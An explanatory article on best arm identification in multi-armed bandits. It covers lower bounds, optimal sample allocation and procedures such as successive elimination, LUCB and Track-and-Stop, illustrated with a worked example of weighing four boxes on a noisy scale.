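# Best arm identification and its use as a benchmark for agents that must find the heaviest object

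## Finding the best option by sampling

Best arm identification is the statistical problem of finding the best of several options by sampling them, such as finding the heaviest of four sealed boxes with an unreliable scale. Each reading is near the true weight but may be too high or too low, so one reading per box is not enough to be sure which is heaviest. The average of many readings tends to be more accurate, but every weighing takes time. A box that is clearly light needs only a reading or two, while two boxes of nearly equal weight may need dozens. After each reading, the person weighing the boxes has to decide whether to stop and which box to name, or which box to weigh next.

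The same problem arises wherever someone must pick one of several options and can learn about them only through noisy trials. In an adaptive clinical trial, doctors compare treatments on a limited number of patients and use earlier outcomes to decide which treatments later patients receive. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) describes a company that briefly tests versions of its website and then shows the winner to a much larger audience. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) lists other uses, including tuning machine-learning systems and judging cartoon captions by crowdsourcing.

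### The formal problem

Statisticians and computer scientists call each option an arm, after the lever on a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A multi-armed bandit is a row of such machines with different average payouts. In the weighing problem, an arm is a box, and a sample (or pull) is one weighing. Arm i has a mean, μᵢ, which is the value its average reading would approach if it were weighed endlessly. Each reading equals that mean plus noise, a random error that averages out to zero. The experimenter sees the readings but not the means. An instance is one particular set of means. The best arm is the one with the highest mean, μ*, and the gap Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ is how far arm i's mean falls below μ*.

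The standard model also assumes independence. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) treats each pull as a fresh random draw from the chosen arm's own distribution, whatever happened on earlier pulls. Repetition helps because independent errors tend to cancel, and the typical error of an average of n readings is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one reading. If the scale repeated its first error every time, a thousand weighings would be no more accurate than one. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973), by the statistician Herman Chernoff, gives an example outside this model, in which a physician diagnoses an illness by a succession of tests. Each result depends on the previous ones, and repeating a test serves only to correct experimental error.

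*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) divides a complete procedure into three rules. The sampling rule uses the readings so far to pick the next arm. The stopping rule determines when sampling ends, also using only the readings so far. The recommendation rule selects an arm at the end, usually the one with the highest average. Separating the rules is useful because an experimenter can do one part well and another badly, for example by dividing the weighings sensibly between the boxes but stopping too soon.

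### Capping the error or capping the samples

No finite number of noisy readings can identify the best arm with certainty. In the fixed-confidence setting, the experimenter therefore chooses in advance a tolerated probability of error, δ, such as 0.05. The goal is a procedure that names the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ and uses as few samples as possible on average. This expected number of samples is the procedure's sample complexity.

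Garivier and Kaufmann require the guarantee to hold on every instance that has a single best arm, and a procedure that meets this requirement is δ-correct. Covering every instance rules out procedures that succeed only by luck. For example, a person who always names the first box without weighing anything is right whenever that box happens to be the heaviest. The requirement leaves out instances with tied best arms because no number of readings could break an exact tie. Near-ties remain and can make the experiment very long, so many researchers accept any arm whose mean is within a small tolerance ε of the best.

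The fixed-confidence setting also requires the experimenter to assess the evidence as it comes in. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considered an experimenter who tests whether a mean exceeds zero, using a threshold that chance alone would cross in one experiment out of a thousand if the sample size were fixed. If the experimenter instead checks after each observation and stops at the first crossing, a crossing is certain to happen eventually, even when the true mean is zero. A valid stopping rule has to allow for these repeated checks.

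In the fixed-budget setting, the experimenter fixes the number of samples, T, and tries to minimize the probability of error. The experimenter uses all T samples, even if the first few settle the question, and has no guaranteed error level at the end, because the error depends on the unknown gaps between the options' means. A trial with 200 enrolled patients fits this setting. A laboratory that can easily repeat a measurement and must be able to defend its answer is closer to the fixed-confidence setting, which guarantees an error level but does not fix the number of samples in advance.

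Both settings count every wrong answer as equally bad. Bubeck and colleagues instead score the recommendation by its simple regret, the difference between the mean of the best arm and the mean of the chosen arm. If the heaviest box has mass 0.9, choosing a box of mass 0.7 gives a regret of 0.2, and choosing one of mass 0.1 gives a regret of 0.8. Chernoff assigned one loss to each sample and another to a mistake, and minimised the total.

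### How fast evidence builds up

Whichever limit the experimenter chooses, the difficulty of an instance depends on how quickly readings distinguish one possible mean from another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this speed. Suppose that a box has mean x, and compare x with another possible value, y. For each reading, divide its probability if the mean is x by its probability if the mean is y, and take the logarithm, which is positive when the reading favours x and negative when it favours y. Because the readings are independent, their logarithms add up. The divergence d(x, y) is the average logarithm per reading when the mean is x, so after n readings the total evidence against y is on average n × d(x, y).

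For Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ, the divergence has a short form:

d(x, y) = (x − y)² / (2σ²)

This follows from the logarithm of the ratio for a reading X, which is [(X − y)² − (X − x)²] / (2σ²). The squared distance of a reading from its own mean x averages σ², and its squared distance from y averages σ² + (x − y)², so the numerator averages (x − y)².

With σ = 0.2, each reading of a box of mass 0.9 gives 0.04/0.08 = 0.5 units of evidence against a mass of 0.7, and 0.64/0.08 = 8 units against a mass of 0.1. A difference four times as large gives sixteen times the evidence. This is why telling apart two means with gap Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, a well-known rule of thumb that *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) extended from two arms to many. Chernoff explains that the divergence is important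 because it measures how fast the probability assigned to a false hypothesis falls towards zero as data accumulate.

For other kinds of readings, the order of x and y can matter. If each sample is a success or a failure, with x and y the probabilities of success, the formula becomes d(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)). A fair coin then provides about 0.51 units of evidence per toss against the claim that it lands heads 10% of the time, while a coin that lands heads 10% of the time provides only about 0.37 against the claim that it is fair.

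### Why earning reward is a different aim

The ordinary bandit problem has the same arms and noise, but every sample is also a payoff. The player tries to collect as much as possible over T pulls or, equivalently, to minimize regret, the expected shortfall against a player who pulls the best arm every time. Robbins posed the problem with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for each head, and remarked that there is "no terminal decision to make". His solution reserves some toss numbers for coin A and others for coin B, spaced so widely that their share of all tosses shrinks to zero. On all remaining tosses, the player uses the coin with the higher average so far. In the long run, the player earns as much per toss as the better coin would give. The method works because the player tosses the worse coin ever more rarely, but this also leaves little data for estimating how much worse that coin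 is.

Suppose two machines pay 0.9 and 0.7 on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985, as Kaufmann and Garivier explain, that any player who does well on every instance must, in the long run, pull an inferior machine at least log T / d(μ₂, μ₁) times in T pulls, where d is the divergence between the two machines' reward distributions. The best methods for earning reward pull it no more often than that. Here the divergence is 0.5, so the count is 2 log T, or about 14 pulls of the worse machine in a thousand and 28 in a million. After a thousand pulls, the player's estimate of the better machine's mean has a standard error of about 0.006, compared with 0.053 for the worse machine. Dividing the pulls equally would give an equally precise estimate of the difference between the machines after only 56 pulls.

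The gap grows with time. Under the simplifying assumption that the pull counts are fixed in advance, the reward earner's chance of naming the wrong machine falls roughly like 1/T, while with equal division it falls roughly like e^(−T/8).

Bubeck and colleagues proved a general version for three or more arms that pay either 0 or 1. The smaller the regret that a method guarantees during sampling, the larger the simple regret of its final recommendation must be on some ordering of the arms. The proof relies on the chance that the best arm pays nothing in all m of its pulls, which leaves the player no reason to recommend it. That chance shrinks exponentially in m, so when m grows only like log T, the chance of a mistake shrinks no faster than a power of T. The theorem concerns long experiments, however. For small or moderate numbers of pulls, they found that some reward-earning methods recommend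 better arms than equal division does.

The right aim depends on how much the outcomes during the experiment matter. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial for a severe disease, where every patient needs a cure, with tests of cosmetic cream formulas, where only the product eventually sold matters. Businesses often fall in between. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) notes that Google Analytics and the clothing service Stitch Fix adopted Thompson sampling, a reward-earning method, for experiments that end with the choice of a single option, although such methods are slow to gather the information needed for that choice. Conversely, Kaufmann and Garivier report that, for two Gaussian arms, a player who first identifies the better arm and then commits to it incurs at least twice the regret of one who uses a good reward-earning method.

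### Origins in experimental design

The stopping rule is the oldest part of the theory. Until the 1940s, statisticians mostly fixed the sample size before collecting data. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) replaced this with a test in which the statistician can accept the hypothesis, reject it, or observe again after each observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for a choice between two simple hypotheses, Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error probabilities no larger than its own.

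Wald's test has only one source of data, so it doesn't address which source to sample. Robbins studied this question for two populations with different, unknown variances. The best way to estimate the difference between their means from a fixed number of observations is to sample each population in proportion to its standard deviation. Estimating that proportion requires a pilot sample, but a small pilot gives a poor estimate and a large one leaves too few observations to make use of it. Robbins called this dilemma characteristic of all problems of sequential design. It also arises in best arm identification, where the best division of samples depends on the unknown means.

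Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, made selecting the best population a goal in its own right. The usual method at the time was to test whether all the means were equal, which Milton and Rizvi observe is often inadequate for an experimenter who wants to find the best drug or fertilizer. In Bechhofer's procedure, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and the desired probability of a correct ranking, and uses these to calculate how many observations to take from each population. For two boxes that differ by 0.2, a scale with σ = 0.2 and a required probability of 95%, the experimenter needs six readings of each box. The plan is simple to carry out, but it does not adapt to the data, so the experimenter weighs every box equally often, even those that early readings suggest are too light to be the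 heaviest.

Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) combines the choice of what to sample with the choice of when to stop. A scientist uses the results of early experiments to design more informative ones, and stops when the evidence is strong enough to announce a conclusion. The task is to decide which of several hypotheses is true, such as "box 1 is the heaviest" or "box 2 is the heaviest" in the weighing problem. At each step, Chernoff's method takes the hypothesis that currently looks true and uses Kullback-Leibler divergence to choose the experiment that builds evidence fastest against the rival that is hardest to rule out. He proved the method optimal in the limit as the cost per observation approaches zero. It is less reliable in small samples because, as he later acknowledged, it treats an estimate from a few observations as if it were as reliable as one from many.

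Machine-learning researchers came to the problem through work on bandits. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) studied the fixed-confidence form and, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, were the first to propose successive elimination, in which the experimenter samples all the remaining arms in rounds and drops those that are clearly worse. Audibert and colleagues studied the fixed-budget form in 2010. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) describes best arm identification as a problem of Chernoff's type and calls it surprising that the literature had not discussed this link to older work, even though statisticians, simulation researchers and machine-learning researchers had separately derived measures of the problem's difficulty.

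### The running example

The theory below uses an example with four objects whose mean masses are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Each reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which the experimenter knows. The experimenter doesn't know the masses or which object is which. In the table, the divergence is the average evidence that one reading of the heaviest object provides against its mass being the one in that row. The last column gives the chance that a single reading of the lighter object exceeds a single reading of the heaviest.

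| Object | Mean mass | Gap | Divergence from 0.9 | Chance of a misleading pair of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.125 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.2% |

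## The fewest samples that suffice and how to divide them

An experimenter who knew the objects' masses could calculate the lowest average number of samples that any δ-correct procedure could achieve, and the best way to divide those samples between the objects. In practice the masses are unknown, so the experimenter cannot tell in advance how many samples will be needed. For the four objects in the running example, with a tolerated error of 5%, the minimum average is about 22 samples, of which about 21 should go to the two heaviest objects.

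### Telling two instances apart

Suppose four objects have masses of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, so object 1 is the heaviest. If object 2 had a mass of 0.95 instead of 0.7, it would be the heaviest. The experimenter cannot see the masses and so follows the same rules for weighing the objects and naming one in both cases. A δ-correct procedure with δ = 0.05 must name object 1 at least 95% of the time in the first case and at most 5% of the time in the second. Only the readings can produce that difference, so the experimenter must collect enough of them to tell the two cases apart.

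Statisticians call this comparison of one event under two sets of probabilities a change of measure. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) turned it into a compact inequality, which follows in three steps.

The first step is to add up the evidence for the true instance μ against the alternative λ. Each sample of arm i provides d(μᵢ, λᵢ) units of evidence on average, where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example, the two instances differ only in object 2, so each weighing of object 2 provides on average 0.25²/0.08, or about 0.78 units, and weighing any other object provides none.

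The second step accounts for the stopping rule, which makes the number of samples random. Wald's lemma shows that, as long as the decision to stop uses only past readings, the expected total evidence is still each arm's expected number of samples times its divergence, summed over the arms.

The third step reduces all the data to a single yes-or-no fact, namely whether the procedure named object 1. A summary cannot hold more evidence than the data it came from. If "yes" has probability 0.95 under one instance and 0.05 under the other, the evidence in the summary is the divergence between two biased coins, 0.95 log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.95), which is about 2.65. Putting the steps together, with E[Nᵢ] for the expected number of samples of arm i, every δ-correct procedure satisfies

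E[N₁] d(μ₁, λ₁) + … + E[N_K] d(μ_K, λ_K) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ)

for every alternative λ with a different best arm. Here kl is the two-coin divergence, and K is the number of arms. In the example, the experimenter needs at least 2.65/0.78, or about 3.4, samples of object 2 on average to guard against this one alternative.

The right-hand side grows slowly as the tolerated error δ shrinks. It is 2.65 when δ is 5%, 4.5 when it is 1% and 6.9 when it is 0.1%, and for very small δ it is close to log(1/δ). Each tenfold cut in δ therefore raises the evidence required by about 2.3.

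### The most confusable alternative

Any alternative gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much stronger than others. The simplest alternatives change one object's weight at a time. Raising object 2 from 0.7 to just above 0.9 changes the right answer, and each weighing of object 2 provides 0.5 units of evidence against this alternative, so object 2 needs at least 5.3 samples. By the same reasoning, object 3 needs at least 0.85 and object 4 at least 0.33. Lowering object 1 to just below 0.7 shows that it also needs at least 5.3, for a total of about 12 samples. Kaufmann and colleagues proved the general form of this bound, which is a sum over the arms.

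The true minimum is nearly twice as large, because moving two objects at once can be much harder to detect. If objects 1 and 2 both have a mass of about 0.8, with object 2 slightly heavier, each has moved by only 0.1. Halving a distance divides the evidence by four, so weighing either object provides only 0.125 units. The experimenter needs about 21 samples of the two objects combined to rule out this possibility, and that would be the minimum if there were only these two objects. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that with two arms and equal Gaussian noise, the minimum is 8σ²/Δ² times the confidence term kl(δ, 1 − δ), and that a stopping rule published by Robbins in 1970 reaches it as δ approaches zero.

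The same inequality explains why the number of pulls needed is different when the goal is to earn reward. Kaufmann and Garivier use it to derive Lai and Robbins's minimum number of pulls for an inferior slot machine, by raising only that machine's mean. A player trying to earn reward pulls the best machine so often that even a small change in its mean would soon show up in the data, so the only alternatives left to rule out are those in which the rarely pulled machine is better than it seems.

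### The lower bound

A δ-correct procedure has to guard against all the alternatives at once. Let τ be the number of samples when the procedure stops, and let wᵢ be the share of them that goes to arm i, so that E[Nᵢ] = wᵢ E[τ]. The inequality then reads

E[τ] × (w₁ d(μ₁, λ₁) + … + w_K d(μ_K, λ_K)) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The sum in brackets is the average evidence per sample against λ. The alternative with the smallest sum is the hardest to rule out, and it determines how many samples the experimenter needs. A good allocation makes this smallest sum as large as possible. Garivier and Kaufmann express the result as

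Suppose an algorithm must identify the best of K arms with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the arms' true means μ₁, …, μ_K. Its expected number of samples then satisfies E[τ] ≥ T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T* = max over w of min over λ of (w₁ d(μ₁, λ₁) + … + w_K d(μ_K, λ_K)). Here w₁, …, w_K are the fractions of samples given to each arm, and λ ranges over the sets of means for which a different arm is best. The term d(μₐ, λₐ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between arm a's reward distributions with means μₐ and λₐ, and kl(δ, 1 − δ) is the divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means δ and 1 − δ. The w that attains the maximum is the best way to divide the samples as δ approaches 0.

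The maximum is over all allocations, and the minimum is over all instances with a different best arm. T* is the characteristic time of the instance. It depends only on the masses and the noise, while the second factor depends only on the tolerated error. The bound holds for every δ-correct procedure because the shares of samples a procedure uses are one of the allocations in the maximum, so they cannot do better than the best allocation.

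*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2025) describes the formula as a game. The experimenter picks an allocation to identify the best arm quickly, and an opponent responds with a confounding instance, in which a different arm is best.

If the experimenter divides the samples equally, the opponent can lower the value of object 1 and raise a challenger's until the two are equal. For object 2 this happens at 0.8, and the experimenter gets 0.0625 units of evidence per sample. For object 3 it happens at 0.65 and gives 0.39 units, and for object 4 it happens at 0.5 and gives 1.0. The opponent chooses object 2, so the experimenter needs 2.65/0.0625, or about 42, samples. By then the evidence against object 4 is sixteen times what the guarantee requires, so the experimenter could have used most of object 4's weighings on objects 1 and 2 instead.

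### The best division with Gaussian noise

With equal Gaussian noise, the experimenter's best reply has an almost explicit form. If the experimenter has weighed the best object N₁ times and a challenger Nₐ times, the opponent's cheapest move is to place both at their average mass, weighted by the number of samples. The evidence against this alternative is

[N₁Nₐ / (N₁ + Nₐ)] × Δₐ² / (2σ²).

This is the squared gap divided by twice the variance of the estimated gap, since the difference between the two averages has variance σ²(1/N₁ + 1/Nₐ).

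At the optimum, the evidence against every challenger is equal. If one challenger had more than the others, the experimenter could take a few samples from it, give them to the rest and raise the smallest value. This alone doesn't determine how much to sample the best object, whose readings count in every comparison. Suppose the experimenter weighs the best object once more and keeps the evidence against every challenger constant, which means keeping 1/N₁ + 1/Nₐ constant. The experimenter can then drop about (Nₐ/N₁)² samples of challenger a. If the savings over all challengers add up to more than one sample, the extra weighing pays for itself. If they add up to less than one, the experimenter should weigh the best object less. The optimum lies where they equal exactly one:

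(w₂/w₁)² + (w₃/w₁)² + … + (w_K/w₁)² = 1.

With a single challenger the ratio is 1, so the two objects get equal shares. With nine equally heavy challengers each ratio is 1/3, so the best object gets a quarter of all samples and each challenger a twelfth. In *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits*, Barrier, Garivier and Kocák (2022) explain that each challenger needs fewer samples than it would if it were the only one, because every weighing of the best object serves all the comparisons.

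The two conditions together determine the allocation. Equal evidence requires wₐ/w₁ = 1/(rΔₐ² − 1) with the same r for every challenger, and only one value of r makes the squares of these ratios sum to 1. In the running example, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, so r is about 50.1. The ratios are then 0.996, 0.087 and 0.032, and their squares are 0.991, 0.008 and 0.001.

Dividing by the sum, 1 + 0.996 + 0.087 + 0.032 = 2.115, gives shares of 47.3%, 47.1%, 4.1% and 1.5%. The characteristic time is 2σ²r/w₁, or about 8.5, and multiplying this by 2.65 gives about 22 samples.

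Any one challenger can now be the opponent's choice, because the evidence against each is the same, about 0.118 units per sample. Degenne and Koolen (2019), in *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers*, prove that the opponent also has a best strategy, which is to choose at random among at most K alternatives. In the running example three are enough:

| Challenger | Share of samples | Closest alternative (masses of objects 1 to 4) | How often the opponent picks it |
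|---|---|---|---|
| Object 2 | 47.1% | 0.80, 0.80, 0.4, 0.1 | 94% |
| Object 3 | 4.1% | 0.86, 0.7, 0.86, 0.1 | 4.5% |
| Object 4 | 1.5% | 0.875, 0.7, 0.4, 0.875 | 1.6% |

Against this mixture, weighing any of the four objects gives the same 0.118 units on average, so the experimenter cannot gain by choosing different objects. The opponent cannot gain by choosing different alternatives either.

### What makes an instance expensive

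T* rarely has a simple formula, but for Gaussian noise Garivier and Kaufmann show that it lies between the sum of 2σ²/Δᵢ² over all the arms and twice that sum. The sum uses the smallest gap among the other arms as the best arm's gap. In the running example, the bounds are 4.4 and 8.9, and T* is 8.5.

With two arms, T* equals the upper limit. It moves towards the lower limit as the number of equally close challengers grows, because every comparison uses the same samples of the best arm. With 99 equal challengers, T* is 1.2 times the sum.

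The smallest gap usually matters most. The next table changes only the mass of object 2 in the running example. The last two columns give the lower bound at δ = 0.05 for the best allocation and for procedures that divide their samples equally.

| Mass of object 2 | Best shares for objects 1 to 4 | T* | Fewest samples | Fewest with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41%, 36%, 18%, 5% | 2.6 | 7 | 11 |
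| 0.7 | 47%, 47%, 4%, 1.5% | 8.5 | 22 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 49%, 49%, 1%, 0.4% | 32 | 86 | 170 |
| 0.85 | 50%, 50%, 0.3%, 0.1% | 128 | 340 | 678 |

Halving the gap Δ from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the minimum number of samples by 3.8, and halving it again multiplies it by almost exactly 4. The minimum is approximately proportional to 1/Δ², and the approximation improves as the second-heaviest object gets further from the lighter ones. Reducing the tolerated error adds far fewer samples. When object 2 has a mass of 0.7, going from a 5% error to a 1% error raises the minimum from 22 samples to 38, while narrowing the gap by 0.1 at a 5% error raises it from 22 to 86.

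If the experimenter had only objects 1 and 2 to compare, the minimum would be about 21 samples, so objects 3 and 4 add only one. An experimenter who knew the masses would therefore use nearly all the samples on the top two. This holds only when the second-heaviest object is much heavier than the third. For four arms with means 0.9, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, Barrier and colleagues calculate that the best shares of the samples are 37.5%, 28.6%, 19.5% and 14.4%. The other three arms are almost equally close to the best one, so the experimenter cannot neglect any of them.

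How much a good allocation saves also depends on the pattern of gaps. Equal division needs 4Kσ²/Δ² times the confidence term, where Δ is the smallest gap, and any allocation needs at least 8σ²/Δ² times that term. The best allocation therefore reduces the number of samples by at most a factor of K/2, which is 2 for four objects. In the running example the factor is 1.9. If all three challengers had a mass of 0.7, the best allocation would need about 40 samples and equal division 42. With a hundred objects and only one close to the heaviest, the best allocation can use nearly fifty times fewer samples than equal division.

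### How closely a real experimenter can approach the bound

The bound holds at every δ, but a procedure can match it only in the limit of small δ. At δ = 0.05, the best allocation assigns about 10.6 samples each to objects 1 and 2, 0.9 to object 3 and 0.3 to object 4. Assigning 0.3 samples to object 4 means weighing it in about one experiment out of three, but an experimenter who doesn't already know that it is light has to weigh it at least once in every experiment.

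Barrier and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using five arms with means 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 and a noise standard deviation of 1. They ran Track-and-Stop, a procedure that estimates the best allocation as it goes, a thousand times at each error level:

| Tolerated error | Lower bound | Average samples used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,476 | 3,477 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 3,782 | 5,584 | 1.5 |
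| 0.001% | 9,669 | 11,439 | 1.2 |

The procedure used a more lenient stopping threshold than the proofs allow, so a version with a strict guarantee would need even more samples. At the error levels most experimenters use, they should therefore expect to need well over the number of samples given by the lower bound. Part of the difference is the samples needed to learn the gaps, which a bound based on the confidence term leaves out.

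The bound also assumes that the method must be right on every instance, however small the gap. Bechhofer's plan guarantees a correct answer only if the gap is at least 0.2, so it does not have to rule out the difficult alternatives in which both objects weigh about 0.8. It can therefore find the heavier of two objects whose weights differ by 0.2 with 12 weighings in total, although the bound is 21.

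If an experimenter knew that the masses were 0.9 and 0.7, but not which object was which, the only alternative to rule out would be the one with the masses swapped. Each weighing of either object provides 0.5 units of evidence against that alternative, so the bound drops from 21 samples to 5.3. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Wald's sequential test achieves this fourfold reduction when δ is small.

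The experimenter must also know the noise's family of distributions. The best division can be quite different if each sample is a success or a failure. For success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, Garivier and Kaufmann find that the best shares are 39%, 42% and 19%, so the second-best arm gets more samples than the best one. For two Gaussian arms with unequal noise, the best division follows Robbins's rule of sampling each arm in proportion to its standard deviation. If the noise in object 2's readings doubled to 0.4, the characteristic time for objects 1 and 2 alone would rise from 8 to 18 with the best division, or to 20 with equal division.

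### When several arms are tied for best

If two objects tie for heaviest at 0.9, the characteristic time is infinite, because the opponent can make either one lighter by an arbitrarily small amount, leaving the other as the only correct answer. Accepting any object within a tolerance ε of the best makes the time finite.

Degenne and Koolen found the lower bound for problems like this one, where several answers can be correct. Their formula uses the correct answer that is easiest to verify, and the opponent has to propose an instance in which that answer is wrong. With Gaussian noise, a tolerance of 0.1 has the same effect as widening every gap by 0.1. This lowers the characteristic time from 8.5 to 3.9 for the original masses, and from infinity to about 32 for masses of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Unlike the bound for a single best arm, Degenne and Koolen's bound holds only in the limit of small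 δ.

A tie can also be handled without any tolerance if the experimenter knows how many objects share first place. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (Truong, 2025) derives a bound for this case that pools the samples of all the tied objects, as if they were one object. For masses of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the characteristic time is only about 1.4, because the experimenter no longer has to compare the two heaviest objects with each other.

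Truong's proof has a gap because it relies on alternatives in which one lighter object overtakes all the tied ones, and those instances have a single best object instead of the known number. The value is still correct, because Degenne and Koolen's theorem gives the same value when the opponent may use only instances with the right number of ties. Among these, the instance hardest to distinguish from the true one is one where one of the best objects drops out of the tie and a lighter object replaces it.

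## Procedures for sampling and stopping

An experimenter who knew the four masses could confirm the heaviest object with about 22 weighings on average. A real experimenter must learn the masses from the same readings that decide the answer and judge after each one whether to stop. Four families of procedures do this in the fixed-confidence setting. Successive elimination drops objects that look too light. Confidence-bound methods such as LUCB keep weighing the leader and its closest rival. Track-and-Stop follows a running estimate of the best way to divide weighings among the objects, and top-two sampling weighs either a leader or a challenger at each step.

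### Successive elimination

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, designed successive elimination for readings between 0 and 1. With Gaussian noise, it works as follows:

1. Weigh every remaining object once.
2. Compute each object's average and the margin α = σ√(2 log(4Kt²/δ)/t), where t is the number of rounds so far and K is the number of objects at the start.
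3. Drop every object whose average is at least 2α below the highest average.
4. Repeat until one object remains, and name it.

An object's average has at most a δ/K chance of ever differing from its true mass by more than the margin α, because the t² inside the logarithm makes the risk in each round so small that the risks over all rounds add up to less than δ/K. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within its margin in every round. In that case, the experimenter never drops the heaviest object and eventually drops all the others, because the margin shrinks towards zero. Dropping an object with gap Δ takes on the order of log(K/(δΔ))/Δ² readings of that object.

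In the running example, if the averages equalled the true masses, the experimenter would drop object 4 after 5 rounds, object 3 after 15 and object 2 after 124. This takes 268 weighings, twelve times the lower bound. Nearly all of the excess comes from stopping too late, because the weighings are divided almost optimally between the objects. Objects 1 to 4 get 46%, 46%, 5.6% and 1.9% of the weighings, close to the best shares of 47%, 47%, 4% and 1.5%.

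Two other weaknesses do come from the sampling rule. First, the last two surviving arms always receive the same number of readings. Garivier and Kaufmann point out that the procedure therefore can't reach the lower bound unless the best division treats those arms equally. Second, eliminations are permanent. In *Fixing the Loose Brake*, Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the procedure 1,000 times on three arms with means 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 1%. Some runs were still going after 30,000 samples. In all of these, the procedure had already eliminated the best arm, leaving two arms tied at 0.9 that no amount of sampling could separate. The guarantee still holds because the chance of eliminating the best arm is at most δ, but the average number of samples is infinite.

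Accepting any arm within ε of the best makes such runs stop, but they can still take on the order of K/ε² samples, even on instances where the procedure usually finishes far sooner.

When there are many objects, even the log K in the margin adds many weighings. Even-Dar and colleagues avoid it with median elimination, in which the experimenter drops the lighter half of the objects after each round of weighings. The heaviest object then only has to beat the median in each round, which takes less evidence than showing that it leads, but the experimenter must settle for an object within ε of the heaviest.

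### Confidence bounds for the leader and its rival

LUCB, short for lower and upper confidence bounds, also puts a margin around each average, but the experimenter uses the margins to choose what to weigh next:

1. Weigh each object once and compute an interval around each average.
2. Call the object with the highest average the leader. Among the others, call the one whose interval reaches highest the rival.
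3. If the bottom of the leader's interval is above the top of the rival's, stop and name the leader.
4. Otherwise, weigh the leader and the rival once each, update the intervals and return to step 2.

The rival is the object that could most plausibly turn out to be heavier than the leader. An object with a short interval and a low average gets no more readings for now, but it remains a candidate. With the same margins as above, the running example would take about 255 readings instead of 268. The reduction comes entirely from objects 3 and 4, since the top two still need over 120 readings each.

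Jourdan and Degenne (2022), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a UCB-based Top Two Algorithm*, report that the original version, LUCB1, takes at most 292 H log(H/δ) + 16 samples on average, where H is the sum of 2σ²/Δ² over the arms. In the running example H is 4.4, so the bound is about 5,800 weighings. The constant 292 comes more from the proof than from the procedure, but the bound holds at every δ and not only as δ approaches zero. Balagopalan and colleagues adapt an older theorem to show that, beyond a certain number of samples, the chance that LUCB1 is still running after T samples is at most 4δ/T², which limits the risk of endless runs.

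The procedure's weakness is that it samples the leader and the rival once each in every round, so the leader gets half of all samples even when the best division would give it much less. With nine equally heavy challengers, for example, the leader's best share is a quarter.

Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to tighten the intervals for readings that are successes or failures. The interval contains every success rate q for which n × d(average, q) is below a threshold, where n is the number of readings and d is the divergence. For 10 successes in 100 trials and a threshold of 3, it runs from about 0.04 to 0.19, while a standard interval that ignores how the noise depends on the success rate runs from 0 to 0.22. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that KL-LUCB, a version of this method, has a fixed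 positive chance of never stopping on some instances, despite its narrower intervals.

### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann turned the lower bound itself into a procedure. The bound comes with a best division of the samples, which depends on the unknown masses, so the experimenter estimates the masses and uses the division that would be best if the estimates were right. This is the plug-in estimate of the optimal shares. After weighing each object once, the experimenter repeats these steps, with t the number of weighings so far:

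1. Average each object's readings and compute the best shares for those averages.
2. If the smallest likelihood-ratio statistic between the leader and any other object exceeds a threshold, stop and name the leader.
3. If any object has had fewer than √t − K/2 readings, weigh the object with the fewest.
4. Otherwise, weigh the object that is furthest behind its target, which is its share times t.

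Step 3, forced exploration, guards against an early mistake that the plug-in estimate would otherwise preserve. Suppose three objects have masses of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and the first reading of the heaviest is 0.5, which occurs about once in 44 experiments. Objects 2 and 3 now look like the only candidates for heaviest. As the experimenter keeps weighing them, their averages converge, and the estimated best division gives each nearly half the samples. Object 1's estimated share shrinks roughly as 1/t, so its target stays at about one reading, which it has already had. The experimenter may never weigh it again and may compare the two tied objects forever. With forced exploration, object 1 has at least eight readings by the hundredth weighing, enough to bring its average back towards 0.9. Garivier and Kaufmann found that forced exploration rarely matters in practice, but that without it a tie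 for second place leaves a positive chance of never stopping.

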